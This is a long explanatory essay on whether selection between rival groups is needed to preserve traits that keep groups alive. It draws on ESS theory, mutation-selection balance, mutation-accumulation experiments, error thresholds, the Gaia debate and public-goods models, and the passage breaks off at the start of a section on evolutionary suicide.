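# Whether competition between groups is needed for evolutionary stability and group survival

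## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many groups last only while their members keep doing certain things. A herd has to leave enough plants to regrow, and a state has to collect taxes and keep the peace. Since the 1960s biologists have argued about whether evolution can preserve such behaviour when groups do not compete with one another, and writers on culture and government have joined the argument. One side holds that unless groups compete and better ones replace worse ones, the traits that keep a group alive will decay or members who shirk will take over. The other side holds that these traits can persist without rival groups, through competition among members, enforcement inside the group, accurate copying or mere durability.

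The first view is the biologist E. O. Wilson's claim that selfish individuals beat altruists within a group, but groups of altruists beat groups of selfish individuals. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this claim in Edge's *The False Allure of Group Selection* and disagrees with it. If Wilson is right, a group with no rivals is left with only the selection within it, which rewards selfishness. The economist Robin Hanson considers a wider range of systems. In *Will World Government Rot?* he contrasts systems that tend to decay with age (organisms, large software, legal codes, firms, empires) with industries of many competing firms, which keep innovating, and asks which class global governance belongs to. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he suggests that stronger government could let places function with much less competition, and that their cultures might then drift further into dysfunction.

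Wilson and Hanson reach similar conclusions by different mechanisms. Wilson's selfish individuals take over because they leave more offspring than the altruists around them. In Hanson's account, a system such as ageing software decays because each change ties together parts that used to be separate, until further change takes too much effort. None of those parts leaves more offspring than the others, so a remedy for cheating might do nothing about this decay.

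### What selection requires

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants survive longer or leave more copies than others. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for it: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. He left the mechanism of inheritance open, so selection can apply to habits people learn from one another as well as to genes.

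The list does not include scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though it takes nothing from the other. He also describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, a mixture that started with equal numbers of each would contain about 1,400 mutants for every original after 41 minutes. So someone who says that a trait needs "competition" may mean that variants struggle over something scarce, or only that they differ in success, which is a much easier condition to meet.

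Natural selection may not even require reproduction. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that selection can work on things that don't reproduce but last for different lengths of time, though they hold that it needs a population of things that differ. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, built a computer model with two types of unit, neither of which can copy itself. The simulation wipes out every unit at regular intervals. While a unit exists, it alters its surroundings so that they later produce more units of its type, and the type that does this more effectively can still win out.

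### Members and groups

Lewontin pointed out that the three conditions still make sense if "population" replaces "individual". The conditions then become that groups vary, that they differ in how often they die out or found new groups, and that new groups resemble their parent groups. Selection among whole groups is called between-group selection, to distinguish it from within-group selection, which acts among the members of one group. Between-group selection does not require war. A group succeeds by avoiding extinction, whatever its size, and by founding colonies that share its character. Genes or habits may still be the things that get copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers use a separate word, "interactor", for whatever meets the environment as a cohesive whole and so makes the copying unequal. In between-group selection,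 the interactor is the group.

One of Lewontin's two documented cases is the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Some years later, researchers tested wild virus on laboratory rabbits and found that it had become milder. Within a single rabbit, a mild strain has no advantage, but mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and do not bite dead ones. Each rabbit therefore holds a group of viruses that dies with its host, and groups whose hosts lived longer had more time to spread.

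A difference in survival between groups does not by itself establish between-group selection. Hermida and Okasha imagine grey squirrels that drive red squirrels to extinction by foraging better. The grey species survives only because its individual members outcompete individual red squirrels. They contrast this with the hypothesis that asexual animal species die out more often because they lack the variation to adapt to sudden changes. If that is true, a property of the species explains its fate, rather than selection among individuals. Lewontin expected between-group selection to be weaker than selection among individuals in nearly every case, since populations form and die out far more slowly than their members are born and die. The Price equation gives a way to add the effects of selection between groups and selection among individuals.

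### Uninvadable strategies

People in this dispute call three different things "stable":

- *Uninvadability*: once a strategy is common, no rare alternative can spread against it by selection.
- *Maintenance*: a useful trait stays common in spite of copying errors and chance.
- *Group survival*: the group itself goes on existing.

Uninvadability has an exact definition, due to Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, who named a strategy of this kind an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write E(S,T) for the average payoff to a member who plays S against a partner who plays T, where payoff means contribution to reproductive success. Then S is an ESS if every alternative T satisfies one of these two lines:

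- E(S,S) > E(T,S), so that T earns less than S does against a partner who plays S; or
- E(S,S) = E(T,S), which is a tie, but E(S,T) > E(T,T), so that S earns more than T does against a partner who plays T.

The two lines come from asking how a rare newcomer fares. Let a small share ε of the population play T, and let pairs form at random. A player of S then averages (1 − ε)E(S,S) + εE(S,T), and a player of T averages (1 − ε)E(T,S) + εE(T,T). When ε is tiny, nearly everyone's partner plays S, so the first terms determine which strategy averages more. If those terms are equal, the rare meetings with T determine it, and S has to do better against T than T does against itself.

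The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, played once. Each of two players either cooperates, paying a cost that benefits the other, or defects, taking the benefit without paying. One set of payoffs that fits is:

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

Among defectors, a defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 1, so universal defection is an ESS by the first line of the definition. Among cooperators, a cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 4, so universal cooperation is not an ESS. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call this stability of defection the problem of cooperation.

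If a share p of the population cooperates, cooperators average 1 + 2p points and defectors 2 + 2p. Defectors are always one point ahead, so selection reduces p at every step. The average for the whole population is 2 + p, so selection lowers it from 3 to 2 as cooperators disappear. Selection among members responds to *relative* success, so the absolute rate of reproduction can fall while selection proceeds. Lewontin attributed a widespread confusion among geneticists to overlooking this possibility.

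Maynard Smith and Price deliberately left rival groups out of the definition. They wanted to explain why male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and why mule deer hold back when an opponent exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that deadlier fighting would endanger the species. They doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce this restraint alone, so they looked for a benefit to the individual animal.

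The absence of a rival group supports only a limited conclusion. Van Cleve (2023) argues in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* that the ESS method does not depend on the debate over levels of selection. A modeller can also look for an ESS when the measure of fitness includes the effects of group extinction and group founding. The prisoner's dilemma shows only that defection wins when members meet at random, meet once, and gain or lose only through those meetings.

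### How the three come apart

Maynard Smith and Price's simulation includes a strategy that resists attack but may not last. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies, scoring 60 for a win and −100 for a serious injury. "Hawk" always fights dangerously. "Retaliator" fights by convention unless the opponent turns dangerous, and then hits back. "Mouse" fights by convention but runs away from a dangerous opponent. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averages −18.1 and a Retaliator 29.0, so Hawks cannot invade.

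However, a Mouse among Retaliators also averages 29.0, because nobody attacks it. Retaliators score 29.0 against Mice, and so do Mice against each other. Neither line of the definition excludes Mouse, so strictly speaking Retaliator just misses being an ESS, although the paper counts it as one. Mice can then become common by drift, meaning by chance rather than selection. Once they pass about 7% of the population, the main type becomes a strategy that occasionally tries a dangerous attack and presses on if the opponent does not hit back. Readiness to hit back had kept Hawks out, but nothing maintained that readiness while everybody fought by convention.

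In a population of limited size, even a newcomer at a disadvantage can replace everyone by chance. Molina and Earn (2021) describe a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations, proposed by Nowak and colleagues, under which selection must oppose both the newcomer's initial spread and its eventual takeover. Such opposition makes a takeover less likely but doesn't rule it out.

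Selection can also favour each step towards a group's extinction. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* concerns soil microbes that secrete enzymes to break down organic matter into food. In an isolated, well-mixed site, all the microbes share the food the enzymes release. A mutant that puts a share φ′ of its resources into enzymes therefore grows at a rate (1 − φ′)g − m, where g depends on the food available to all and m is the death rate. A smaller φ′ always gives faster growth. Microbes that invest less in enzymes spread, food runs short, and in the version of the model without chance effects, the population dies out whatever the values of the other parameters. Biologists call this kind of extinction evolutionary suicide.

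It is much less clear how often this happens in nature. Many ecological models produce this outcome, but it has received little empirical attention, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals and self-fertilization in plants among the traits that researchers have suspected of benefiting individuals while raising their species' risk of extinction.

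An outcome can be bad for a group without being fatal to it. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. If winning is worth v, the ESS is to pick a giving-up cost x at random with probability density (1/v)e^(−x/v). On average, the two contestants together use up as much as the prize is worth. The group would do better if everyone displayed very briefly, and Maynard Smith wrote that group selection would not favour this ESS. But v measures only how much better it is to win than to lose, so a population can waste this effort and still survive.

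The same point holds for the defectors in the table. A population of defectors, each with a payoff of 2, survives if members need an average payoff of 1.5 for births to replace deaths, but dies out if they need 2.5. Defection is an ESS in both cases. Mildness in the myxoma virus is the reverse case, because it had no advantage within any one group but still spread through the whole population of viruses.

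### Goals that keep a group alive

A group-survival goal is a goal or disposition of members that raises the chance that their group persists, whether or not it benefits the member who has it. A "goal" here does not require intention, so a virus or a deer can have one. Much of the dispute is about who ends up worse off because of such a goal.

Some of these goals also benefit the individual that acts on them. An animal that avoids needless dangerous fights but answers attacks helps its species avoid injuries, and in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation it also does better than a Hawk. Other goals put the individual at a disadvantage. Lewontin illustrates this with a bank that is short of funds. If all the depositors rush to withdraw, the bank closes and they lose their money, yet each is better off rushing. His biological example is an animal that gathers food ever more efficiently. Selection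 within the group favours it, but in the extreme such a "super herbivore" would eat so much that its own population went extinct.

A sex ratio that helps a group grow can put the mothers who produce it at a disadvantage within the group. The LessWrong page *group selection* compares a group whose mothers each bear two sons and two daughters with one whose mothers each bear one son and three daughters. The group with more daughters has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. But as males become scarcer, each son gives his mother more grandchildren. With ten females to every male, a mother who bears only sons can expect ten times as many grandchildren from each son as other mothers get from each daughter.

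Some goals neither help nor harm the member's own success. Lewontin noted that defenders of group selection appealed to these as well. Selection inside the group does not oppose such a goal, but it does not correct errors in copying it either.

### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 passage that describes Lewontin's three conditions as "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection. Papale and colleagues' model of units that cannot reproduce challenges only the claim that the conditions are necessary.

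The dispute about groups often mixes claims of necessity with claims of sufficiency. "Groups must compete, or the traits that sustain them will be lost" is a claim of necessity. A model in which competition between groups preserves cooperation does not support it, because such a model concerns sufficiency, usually within limits. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), for instance, includes competition between groups throughout. Cooperation persists over a range of relative strengths of the games within and between groups, but stronger selection within groups reduces it.

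A single group that keeps a trait without rivals is enough to refute the claim that competition between groups is necessary, but only for traits of the same kind. Limited fighting shows that a goal that benefits its bearer can spread without competition between groups, but it is not evidence that a goal that disadvantages its bearer can. It is also common to overgeneralize from mechanisms inside a group. If a mechanism can preserve a disadvantageous goal under some conditions, rivals are unnecessary under those conditions, but whether most real groups meet them is a separate factual question. An answer about one sense of stability also doesn't carry over to the others. A group might not need rivals to keep defectors out but still need them, or something else, to stop an unused safeguard from fading.

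## What happens to a trait when nothing competes

Suppose the members of a group share a habit that keeps the group alive but neither helps nor harms the member who has it. New members copy it from old ones, and each copy goes wrong with probability u. If nothing removes the faulty copies, the intact ones become rarer even when no one cheats and there is no rival. After t rounds of copying, the intact share is (1 − u)^t. When u is 1%, about half the copies are intact after 69 rounds and about 37% after 100.

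The formula assumes that errors only turn intact copies into faulty ones, never the reverse. This is an extreme case of mutation bias, a tendency of the copying process to push a trait in one direction. The assumption is often close to the truth, because there are many more ways to break a working habit than to repair a broken one. If faulty copies revert with probability v, the intact share levels off at v/(u + v). With u at 1% and v at 0.01%, that is about 1%.

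A goal that puts members who have it at a disadvantage disappears sooner. If members without it leave 10% more copies than members with it, and u is still 1%, half the members lack it after about 24 rounds, and all but 0.03% lack it after 100.

### How much selection stops the decay

Selection among the members can halt the loss. Suppose a member who loses the habit leaves only 1 − s copies for every one that an intact member leaves. If a share q of the members is faulty, the average member leaves 1 − sq copies, so the intact share is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − sq) each round. The decay stops when this factor equals 1, which happens at q = u/s. If u is 1% and s is 10%, the faulty share settles at 10%. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance.

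The calculation involves only one group, but it requires that the harm to an individual from losing the habit, s, exceed the error rate, u. If s is below u, errors arrive faster than selection can remove them, and the intact habit dies out anyway.

The population also has to be large enough for selection to outweigh drift. In a population of N copies, half of them intact, chance moves the intact share up or down by about 0.5/√N each round, while selection moves it by about s/4, always in the same direction. Chance movements partly cancel, so after t rounds they amount to only √t times a single one. After about N rounds, that is still enough for one variant to take over completely. Selection contributes about sN/4 over the same N rounds. If s is well below 1/N, this contribution is negligible and chance decides which variant takes over. Selection reliably wins only when s is well above 1/N.

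In a population of 100, a single faulty copy with no disadvantage has a 1% chance of eventually replacing all the others. The chance is still about 0.9% if the copy has a 0.1% disadvantage, but less than one in a billion if the disadvantage is 10%.

A trait under no selection is no safer in a large population than in a small one. If each copy has a probability u of being faulty, a population of N produces an average of Nu faulty copies per round. Each has a 1/N chance of taking over, so takeovers happen at rate u whatever the population's size. The same arithmetic applies when the copies are whole groups. Among ten states or ten firms, a trait that improves a group's success by 2% will spread or vanish mostly by luck.

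### Experiments with almost no selection

Biologists can nearly eliminate selection by repeatedly reducing a population to a single cell. In a mutation-accumulation experiment, they let one cell multiply, pick one of its descendants at random to start the next colony, and repeat. As *Warmer temperatures enhance beneficial mutation effects* explains, these bottlenecks make selection so weak relative to drift that almost any nonlethal mutation may become permanent.

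Lines kept without competition can die out quickly. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* describes 20 lines of the single-celled *Tetrahymena thermophila*, all descended from one cell, with a bottleneck every 48 hours. The average line lasted between eight and nine bottlenecks, and after 16, about a month, all 20 were extinct. Under the same treatment, only two of 20 lines of the related *T. pyriformis* died out. Mutations can also build up slowly. The 94 yeast lines in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* went through 100 bottlenecks each, an estimated 2,062 generations. They gained about four single-letter DNA changes per set of chromosomes, and a larger number of changes in repetitive stretches.

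*Genome instability footprint under rapamycin and hydroxyurea treatments* shows the effect of population size on yeast exposed to each drug. When the yeast was repeatedly regrown from single cells, its growth slowed in hydroxyurea, with doubling time rising from 2.06 to 2.42 hours, while in rapamycin doubling time stayed at about 2 hours. When the same lineages evolved in large populations, adapted cells appeared after about 50 generations, with doubling times of 1.91 hours in hydroxyurea and 1.48 in rapamycin. Competition among cells in the same culture was enough to make growth improve instead of slowing or stagnating.

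Selection is also hard to exclude completely. According to *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, average fitness had fallen in every earlier experiment of this type, but it rose in pneumococcus, even though researchers restarted each line from a single colony every day. The lines did not compete with each other, but between transfers each colony grew into a large, crowded population, and cells that survived crowding better were more likely to found the next colony.

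### Loss by error and loss by cost

An unused ability can disappear because copying errors break it and nothing removes the broken versions. It can also disappear because maintaining it takes resources, so members who lose it do better. More accurate copying prevents the first kind of loss but only delays the second, since a single faulty copy can multiply and take over.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment makes it possible to tell the two apart. Since 1988, 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have lived in flasks where glucose is the only food that the original strain could use, so the ability to live on other foods has had little use. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it doubles about 6.6 times.

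An early analysis found that after 20,000 generations the populations had lost many of these abilities, quickly and in similar ways. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) recounts that this similarity suggested trade-offs, in which the changes that helped the bacteria live on glucose made them worse at other things. But the tests had measured respiration with a dye. Leiby and Marx measured growth directly and got different results, which they report in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014).

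They could also see the effect of copying accuracy, because some of the populations had become "mutators", with defective DNA repair and an error rate up to about 100 times normal. The table shows the number of combinations of strain and food in which growth had become faster or slower than the ancestor's.

| Bacteria | Generation | Faster growth | Slower or no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal repair | 20,000 | 118 | 58 |
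| Normal repair | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

Among bacteria with normal DNA repair, gains still outnumbered losses after 50,000 generations, or about 20 years. So accurate DNA copying can preserve an ability for a long time with little selection for it. This isn't a perfect test, because some of the abilities may have helped the bacteria use the acetate that cells excrete or other food that dead cells release. Some gains were probably side effects of adapting to glucose.

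The mutators' losses took a long time to show, as one would expect if errors were accumulating. By generation 50,000, five of the seven strains had become worse at growing on essentially every other food. One of the two exceptions feeds on material from dead cells, so it still needed a varied diet.

A test at a lower temperature also suggests that random mutations caused the losses. Such mutations often make proteins unstable, and Leiby and Marx reasoned that cooler conditions should partly compensate. Mutators had completely lost the ability to grow on a food at 37°C in 61 cases, and they regained it at 30°C in 35 of them. Bacteria with normal DNA repair regained growth in only six of 23 cases.

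When a trait is lost because it lowers fitness, the loss tends to happen early and in every population. All of Lenski's populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early in the experiment. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* reports that yeast in a constant environment repeatedly lost the signalling networks cells use to respond to changes around them. Selection favoured the loss for as long as conditions stayed the same, but when researchers starved three of the mutants, all three did worse because of it. A group-survival goal that matters only in emergencies is similarly vulnerable if it disadvantages members in ordinary times, because those who drop it gain until an emergency comes.

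The cause of a trait's decline is often hard to establish. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports tests of Lenski's bacteria against 15 antibiotics they had not been exposed to during the experiment. Resistance clearly fell ten times as often as it clearly rose. In principle, this could be because mutations damaged resistance that selection no longer maintained, or because resistance was a disadvantage without antibiotics and selection removed it.

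### Copying accurate enough to need no competition

Digital copying can be far more accurate than a cell's, and in principle accurate enough to hold a goal fixed indefinitely. Holding a goal fixed takes more than careful copying, because of a limit the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971. If each symbol in a message of L symbols goes wrong with probability μ per copy, the whole message is copied intact with probability (1 − μ)^L, which is roughly e^(−μL). If an intact message leaves σ copies for every one that a faulty message leaves, selection can preserve the message only if σe^(−μL) exceeds 1, so L must be less than (ln σ)/μ.

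This limit is called the error threshold. If intact messages leave twice as many copies as faulty ones and one symbol in 1,000 is miscopied, the message can be at most about 690 symbols long. The threshold is the earlier condition that s exceed u, except that u now grows with the length of the message. Without selection, σ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a message of any length cannot be reliably preserved.

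Redundancy avoids the limit by correcting errors. With three copies of a message written in zeros and ones, each position can be reset in all three to the symbol that at least two share. A symbol then goes wrong only if at least two copies have an error at the same position in the same round. If the error rate is μ, the probability of this is about 3μ². An error rate of one in 1,000 becomes about three in a million, or about one in 100 million with five copies. The copies have to be corrected regularly, or separate errors will accumulate until the majority is wrong.

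A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the whole message. The receiver recomputes it and, if the two numbers differ, discards the copy and fetches another. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so roughly one random error in 4.3 billion goes undetected. If 1% of copies are faulty before checking, an undetected error occurs about once in 430 billion copies. A message could pass through a billion successive copies and still have a better than 99% chance of being intact.

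Discarding faulty copies is a form of selection, since only intact copies are passed on. But a copy's success depends only on how closely it resembles the original, so no rival group is needed. For a goal that members can write down and check, this is a good answer to the claim that goals must decay unless groups compete.

The answer depends on every copier continuing to run the check. A copier that skips it works faster, so if faster copiers multiply more, checking will decline like any other habit that slows copying. Copying did become less accurate in many of Lenski's flasks. Seven of the 13 strains that Leiby and Marx tested at generation 50,000 were mutators. Leiby and Marx suggest that a high mutation rate often helps a lineage in the short term, because it also produces useful mutations, but harms it later. A checksum also protects only the symbols, so judges can come to read a constitution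 differently even if its text never changes.

Even perfect copying only preserves a goal and doesn't show whether the goal still works. Imagine a fishing village with a rule that it may take 100 tonnes a year from a lake where the fish replace 120. The lake warms, and the fish now replace only 80. If the village copies its rule without error, it will empty the lake. A village that copied carelessly might happen on a lower quota, but nothing would make it keep that quota. The villagers could also revise the rule on purpose, but someone would have to notice the decline and judge which new rule is better, and copying does neither. A dominant power that locked in its goals by copying them exactly would have the same problem.

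### The planet with no competitors

The Gaia debate is about a system that has lasted about four billion years without reproducing and without a known rival. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that life and its surroundings together regulate the Earth and keep it habitable. Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018) point out in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that this regulation must have worked despite a steadily brightening Sun, changing volcanic activity and occasional massive meteorite impacts.

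Evolutionary biologists objected that no process could have selected for such regulation. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle read Lovelock's book soon after it came out and later recalled finding it charming but "deeply wrongheaded" about natural selection. He published a critique in 1981. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* quotes his argument that Lovelock must mean that organisms that help maintain Gaia leave more offspring than those that don't. Doolittle accepted that some of the feedback loops existed, but he thought they were accidental.

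Richard Dawkins made a related objection in 1982, quoted in *Planetary cybernetics timeline*. He wrote that selection could have produced a well-regulated Earth only if the universe were full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, and if successful planets spawned copies of their life elsewhere. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) remark in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that the critics saw Gaia as the ultimate example of group selection and, worse, one with only one group.

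The critics also expected cheating, because an organism that used its own resources to stabilise the climate would lose out to one that enjoyed the same climate without contributing. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) describes the reply that Gaia depends mainly on by-products. Plants and algae release oxygen as a waste product of the process that feeds them, so an organism would gain nothing by withholding it. This answers the objection about cheating but doesn't explain why so many by-products should add up to a stable planet.

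### Selection by survival alone

Doolittle himself later proposed an explanation, arguing that natural selection can work through survival alone, among things that neither reproduce nor compete. Some of them happen to acquire features that help them last, and those features become more common over time among the things that remain.

Suppose that 1,000 societies never meet. Half are fragile, with a 2% chance of collapse each year, and half are durable, with a 0.5% chance. After a century, about 66 fragile and 303 durable societies are left. The durable share has risen from 50% to 82%, although no society defeated, absorbed or imitated another. No individual society has become more durable, and the number of societies has dropped by almost two thirds. This kind of sorting can be important outside biology, and Lenton, Kohler and colleagues extend it to ecosystems and social systems in *Survival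 of the Systems*.

It is much harder to apply to one planet. Hermida and Okasha point out that with a single case nobody can tell selection from luck. They compare it to tossing a coin that is slightly biased towards heads only once. If it lands heads, the bias may or may not have been responsible, and no further evidence is available. Similarly, a biosphere may have a feature that helps it last, yet have lasted by chance.

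In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) looks for the missing population in the distant past. All known life descends from one ancestor, which must have lived among other cells whose lines died out. He treats the descendants of that ancestor as one entity that outlasted its competitors, perhaps because its members could exchange genes and came to fill many ecological roles. He also counts an entity's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance. Hermida and Okasha objected that these early rivals must have disappeared very early, while most of the features that Gaia theory tries to explain arose much later.

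Arthur and Wilkinson, proponents of Gaia, think it doesn't matter whether the process counts as "Darwinian". In their view, selection by survival in its plain form is almost a tautology, since things that survive must have properties that let them survive. It explains more if the survivors also change. Lenton and colleagues describe how this could happen, with longer-lasting systems having more time to acquire further features that help them last. But time alone doesn't favour such features over harmful ones. Lenton concluded in 2025 that survival can filter biospheres, but that only a mechanism inside a biosphere can explain why it should tend to become more stable.

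### Trial and error in a single system

Lenton and colleagues propose one such mechanism, sequential selection, in which a single system makes many trials, one after another. The idea goes back to a machine that the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby built in the 1940s out of four bomb-navigation devices. It had to keep four variables within set limits. Whenever one strayed outside its limits, the machine kept rewiring itself at random until it reached an arrangement that kept all four within them.

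On a planet, the random rewiring happens when new forms of life appear. Some alter their surroundings in a way that settles into a stable state, which then lasts because it is stable. Others push the planet towards the limits of what life can stand, for example by freezing it almost completely. Most life then dies, a few pockets survive, and the process starts again with different organisms.

The weak point is that life may not survive a failed trial, whereas Ashby's machine could fail as often as necessary. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* calls it a debatable assumption that no reset ends all life. If each new arrangement has a probability p of being stable, and each failure has a probability d of being fatal, the chance of reaching stability before extinction is p/(p + d − pd). This is about 53% when p and d are both 10%,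 but drops to about 9% when p is 1% and d is still 10%.

Lenton and colleagues also describe sequential selection as "satisficing rather than optimising". It stops at the first good-enough arrangement and cannot refine it. If each reset erases everything, later arrangements are no better on average than earlier ones.

The outlook improves if something carries over from one trial to the next. Arthur and Nicholson's *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) calls this "sequential selection with memory". Their earlier paper, *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019), suggests that the memory could consist of dormant microbes, places that escape the worst of a climate disaster, and genes that pass between species. A biosphere that restarts with more species has more ways to form a productive and stable community.

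Lenton illustrates the resulting tendency with a gas molecule that wanders through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The molecule moves at random, but it will usually be in the largest box because that box has the most room. Similarly, far more combinations of organisms can make up a large, diverse biosphere than a small one, so random change tends to produce a large, diverse biosphere and takes longer to undo it. In computer models of evolving species, upheavals become rarer as diversity grows, though some still end in disaster. Hermida and Okasha don't dispute that later states may be more resilient, but they deny that this amounts to selection for resilience.

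### How often simulated planets survive

*Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes ExoGaia, a model of planets that have no contact with one another. Each planet's atmosphere can contain eight chemicals, some that warm the planet and some that cool it. Fixed geological reactions convert one chemical into another, and a setting called connectivity is the probability that a reaction links any two of them. One species of microbe arrives, usually when the temperature first becomes suitable. The microbes eat one chemical and excrete another, and as they reproduce they mutate into new species with other diets.

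The team generated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity and started life on each planet 100 times. Each run lasted 500,000 time steps after life arrived. More than 70% of the planets would have become too hot without life.

| Connectivity | Planets where life lasted in all 100 runs | Planets where life never took hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 39 |
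| 0.7 | 64 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 12 |

The surviving planets regulated their temperature through a feedback. When a planet is cooler than the microbes prefer, warming makes them multiply and eat more of the atmosphere, which on balance traps heat, so the planet cools. Above the preferred temperature, warming kills microbes, so the gases build up and the planet gets even hotter.

On some of the remaining planets, life established itself and then died out at unpredictable times. On others, it either failed early or lasted to the end of the run. Nicholson and colleagues call this second group "bottleneck" planets and raise the possibility that Earth came through such a bottleneck and Venus did not.

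ExoGaia shows that a system can maintain itself without rivals, at least in a simple model whose numbers, its makers stress, do not apply to real planets. But a planet's success depended mainly on the fixed chemistry it received at random, and little on selection. Planets did well if they had many loops of reactions that turned the microbes' waste back into food, and such loops became more common as connectivity rose. Having a habitable temperature before life appeared did not help much. Of the 44 planets that would have had one without life, only one kept life going in all 100 runs, because the microbes' feeding tended to push the temperature out of range.

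Persistence can favour durable arrangements that already exist, and with enough trials and some memory it can lead to new ones. But it is poorly suited to building anything intricate, because survival alone does not replace the arrangements that are lost. Ordinary selection can build an eye because each small improvement spreads to many individuals, and the next improvement can arise in any of them.

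Persistence also does not preserve a trait that puts its bearer at a disadvantage. In ExoGaia, every microbe feeds itself, and a stable temperature is a side effect. If regulating the temperature required microbes to leave some food uneaten, those that ate it would multiply faster, however long the planet had already lasted.

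## Competition inside a single group

Many traits that help a group survive also help the members that have them, and competition among members can spread such traits and keep them common. Suppose predators kill 10% of a herd's ordinary members each year but only 5% of those that notice danger sooner, and both kinds breed equally well. The ratio of alert to ordinary animals then grows by about 5.6% a year (0.95/0.90). If alert animals start as 1% of the herd, they make up half of it after about 85 years, and the herd's yearly losses have fallen from 10% to 7.5%. Copying errors at a rate of 0.1% would leave only about 2% of the herd without the trait in the long run, because predators kill more of the animals that lack it.

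The herd gains only if the predators go hungry. If the predators catch a slower neighbour instead, alert animals still become more common, but the herd loses as many members as before. Similarly, skill at finding food adds to what the group eats only if an animal finds food that nobody else would have found, rather than taking it from its neighbours by getting there first.

*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) quotes a related distinction that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane drew in 1932. In a rare and scattered species, he wrote, selection makes organisms fitter in their struggle with the environment, but once a species becomes fairly dense, its members inevitably compete with one another. For example, plants that compete for light may use a lot of resources to grow tall, although no more sunlight falls on them as a group than before.

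### A good that everyone shares

Suppose a trait makes its bearer give up something to benefit the whole group. In a group of n members, each cooperator gives up c and adds b to a common pool, which all n members share equally. If there are k cooperators, a defector ends up with kb/n and a cooperator with kb/n − c. A cooperator therefore gets c less than a defector in the same group, whatever the values of b, n and k.

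When b/n exceeds c, a member has more offspring if it cooperates, but it can still have a larger share of the next generation if it defects. For example, in a group of four where payoffs are numbers of offspring, c is 2 and b is 12, a cooperator gives up 2 offspring and gets 3 back from its own contribution. With three cooperators and one defector, the cooperators have 7 offspring each and the defector has 9, which is 30% of the next generation. If the defector had cooperated, all four would have had 10 offspring, and its share would have been 25%.

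Selection inside one group changes each type's share of the group, so it favours the defector. People who understood the payoffs and cared only about their own total would contribute in this case. The argument therefore applies to traits that spread by copying, not to calculated self-interest.

The rate at which cooperators disappear follows from the same assumptions. Let p be their share of the group, and let each member have w offspring when nobody contributes. The average member then has w + p(b − c) offspring, and in one generation p changes by

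−cp(1 − p) / [w + p(b − c)].

The benefit b appears only in the denominator, so a more valuable good slows the loss of cooperators but cannot stop it. Urgent need for the good does not stop it either. *Controlling evolutionary dynamics to optimize microbial bioremediation* models bacteria in which cooperators make enzymes that break down a poison, at some loss of fitness, and cheaters do not. When both types were equally sensitive to the poison, cheaters could invade a population of cooperators at any poison concentration, and cooperators could never invade a population of cheaters.

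Once the last cooperator has gone, members have w offspring each, so the group dies out if w is below 1.

### How selection can drive a population extinct

Models of evolutionary suicide draw on very different systems, as López-Sepulcre and Rankin note in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* Many use a method called adaptive dynamics. The modeller starts with a population whose members all have the same trait, lets its numbers settle, and asks whether a rare mutant would multiply in the conditions the residents have created. If so, the mutant can replace the residents, and the modeller repeats the question with a new mutant.

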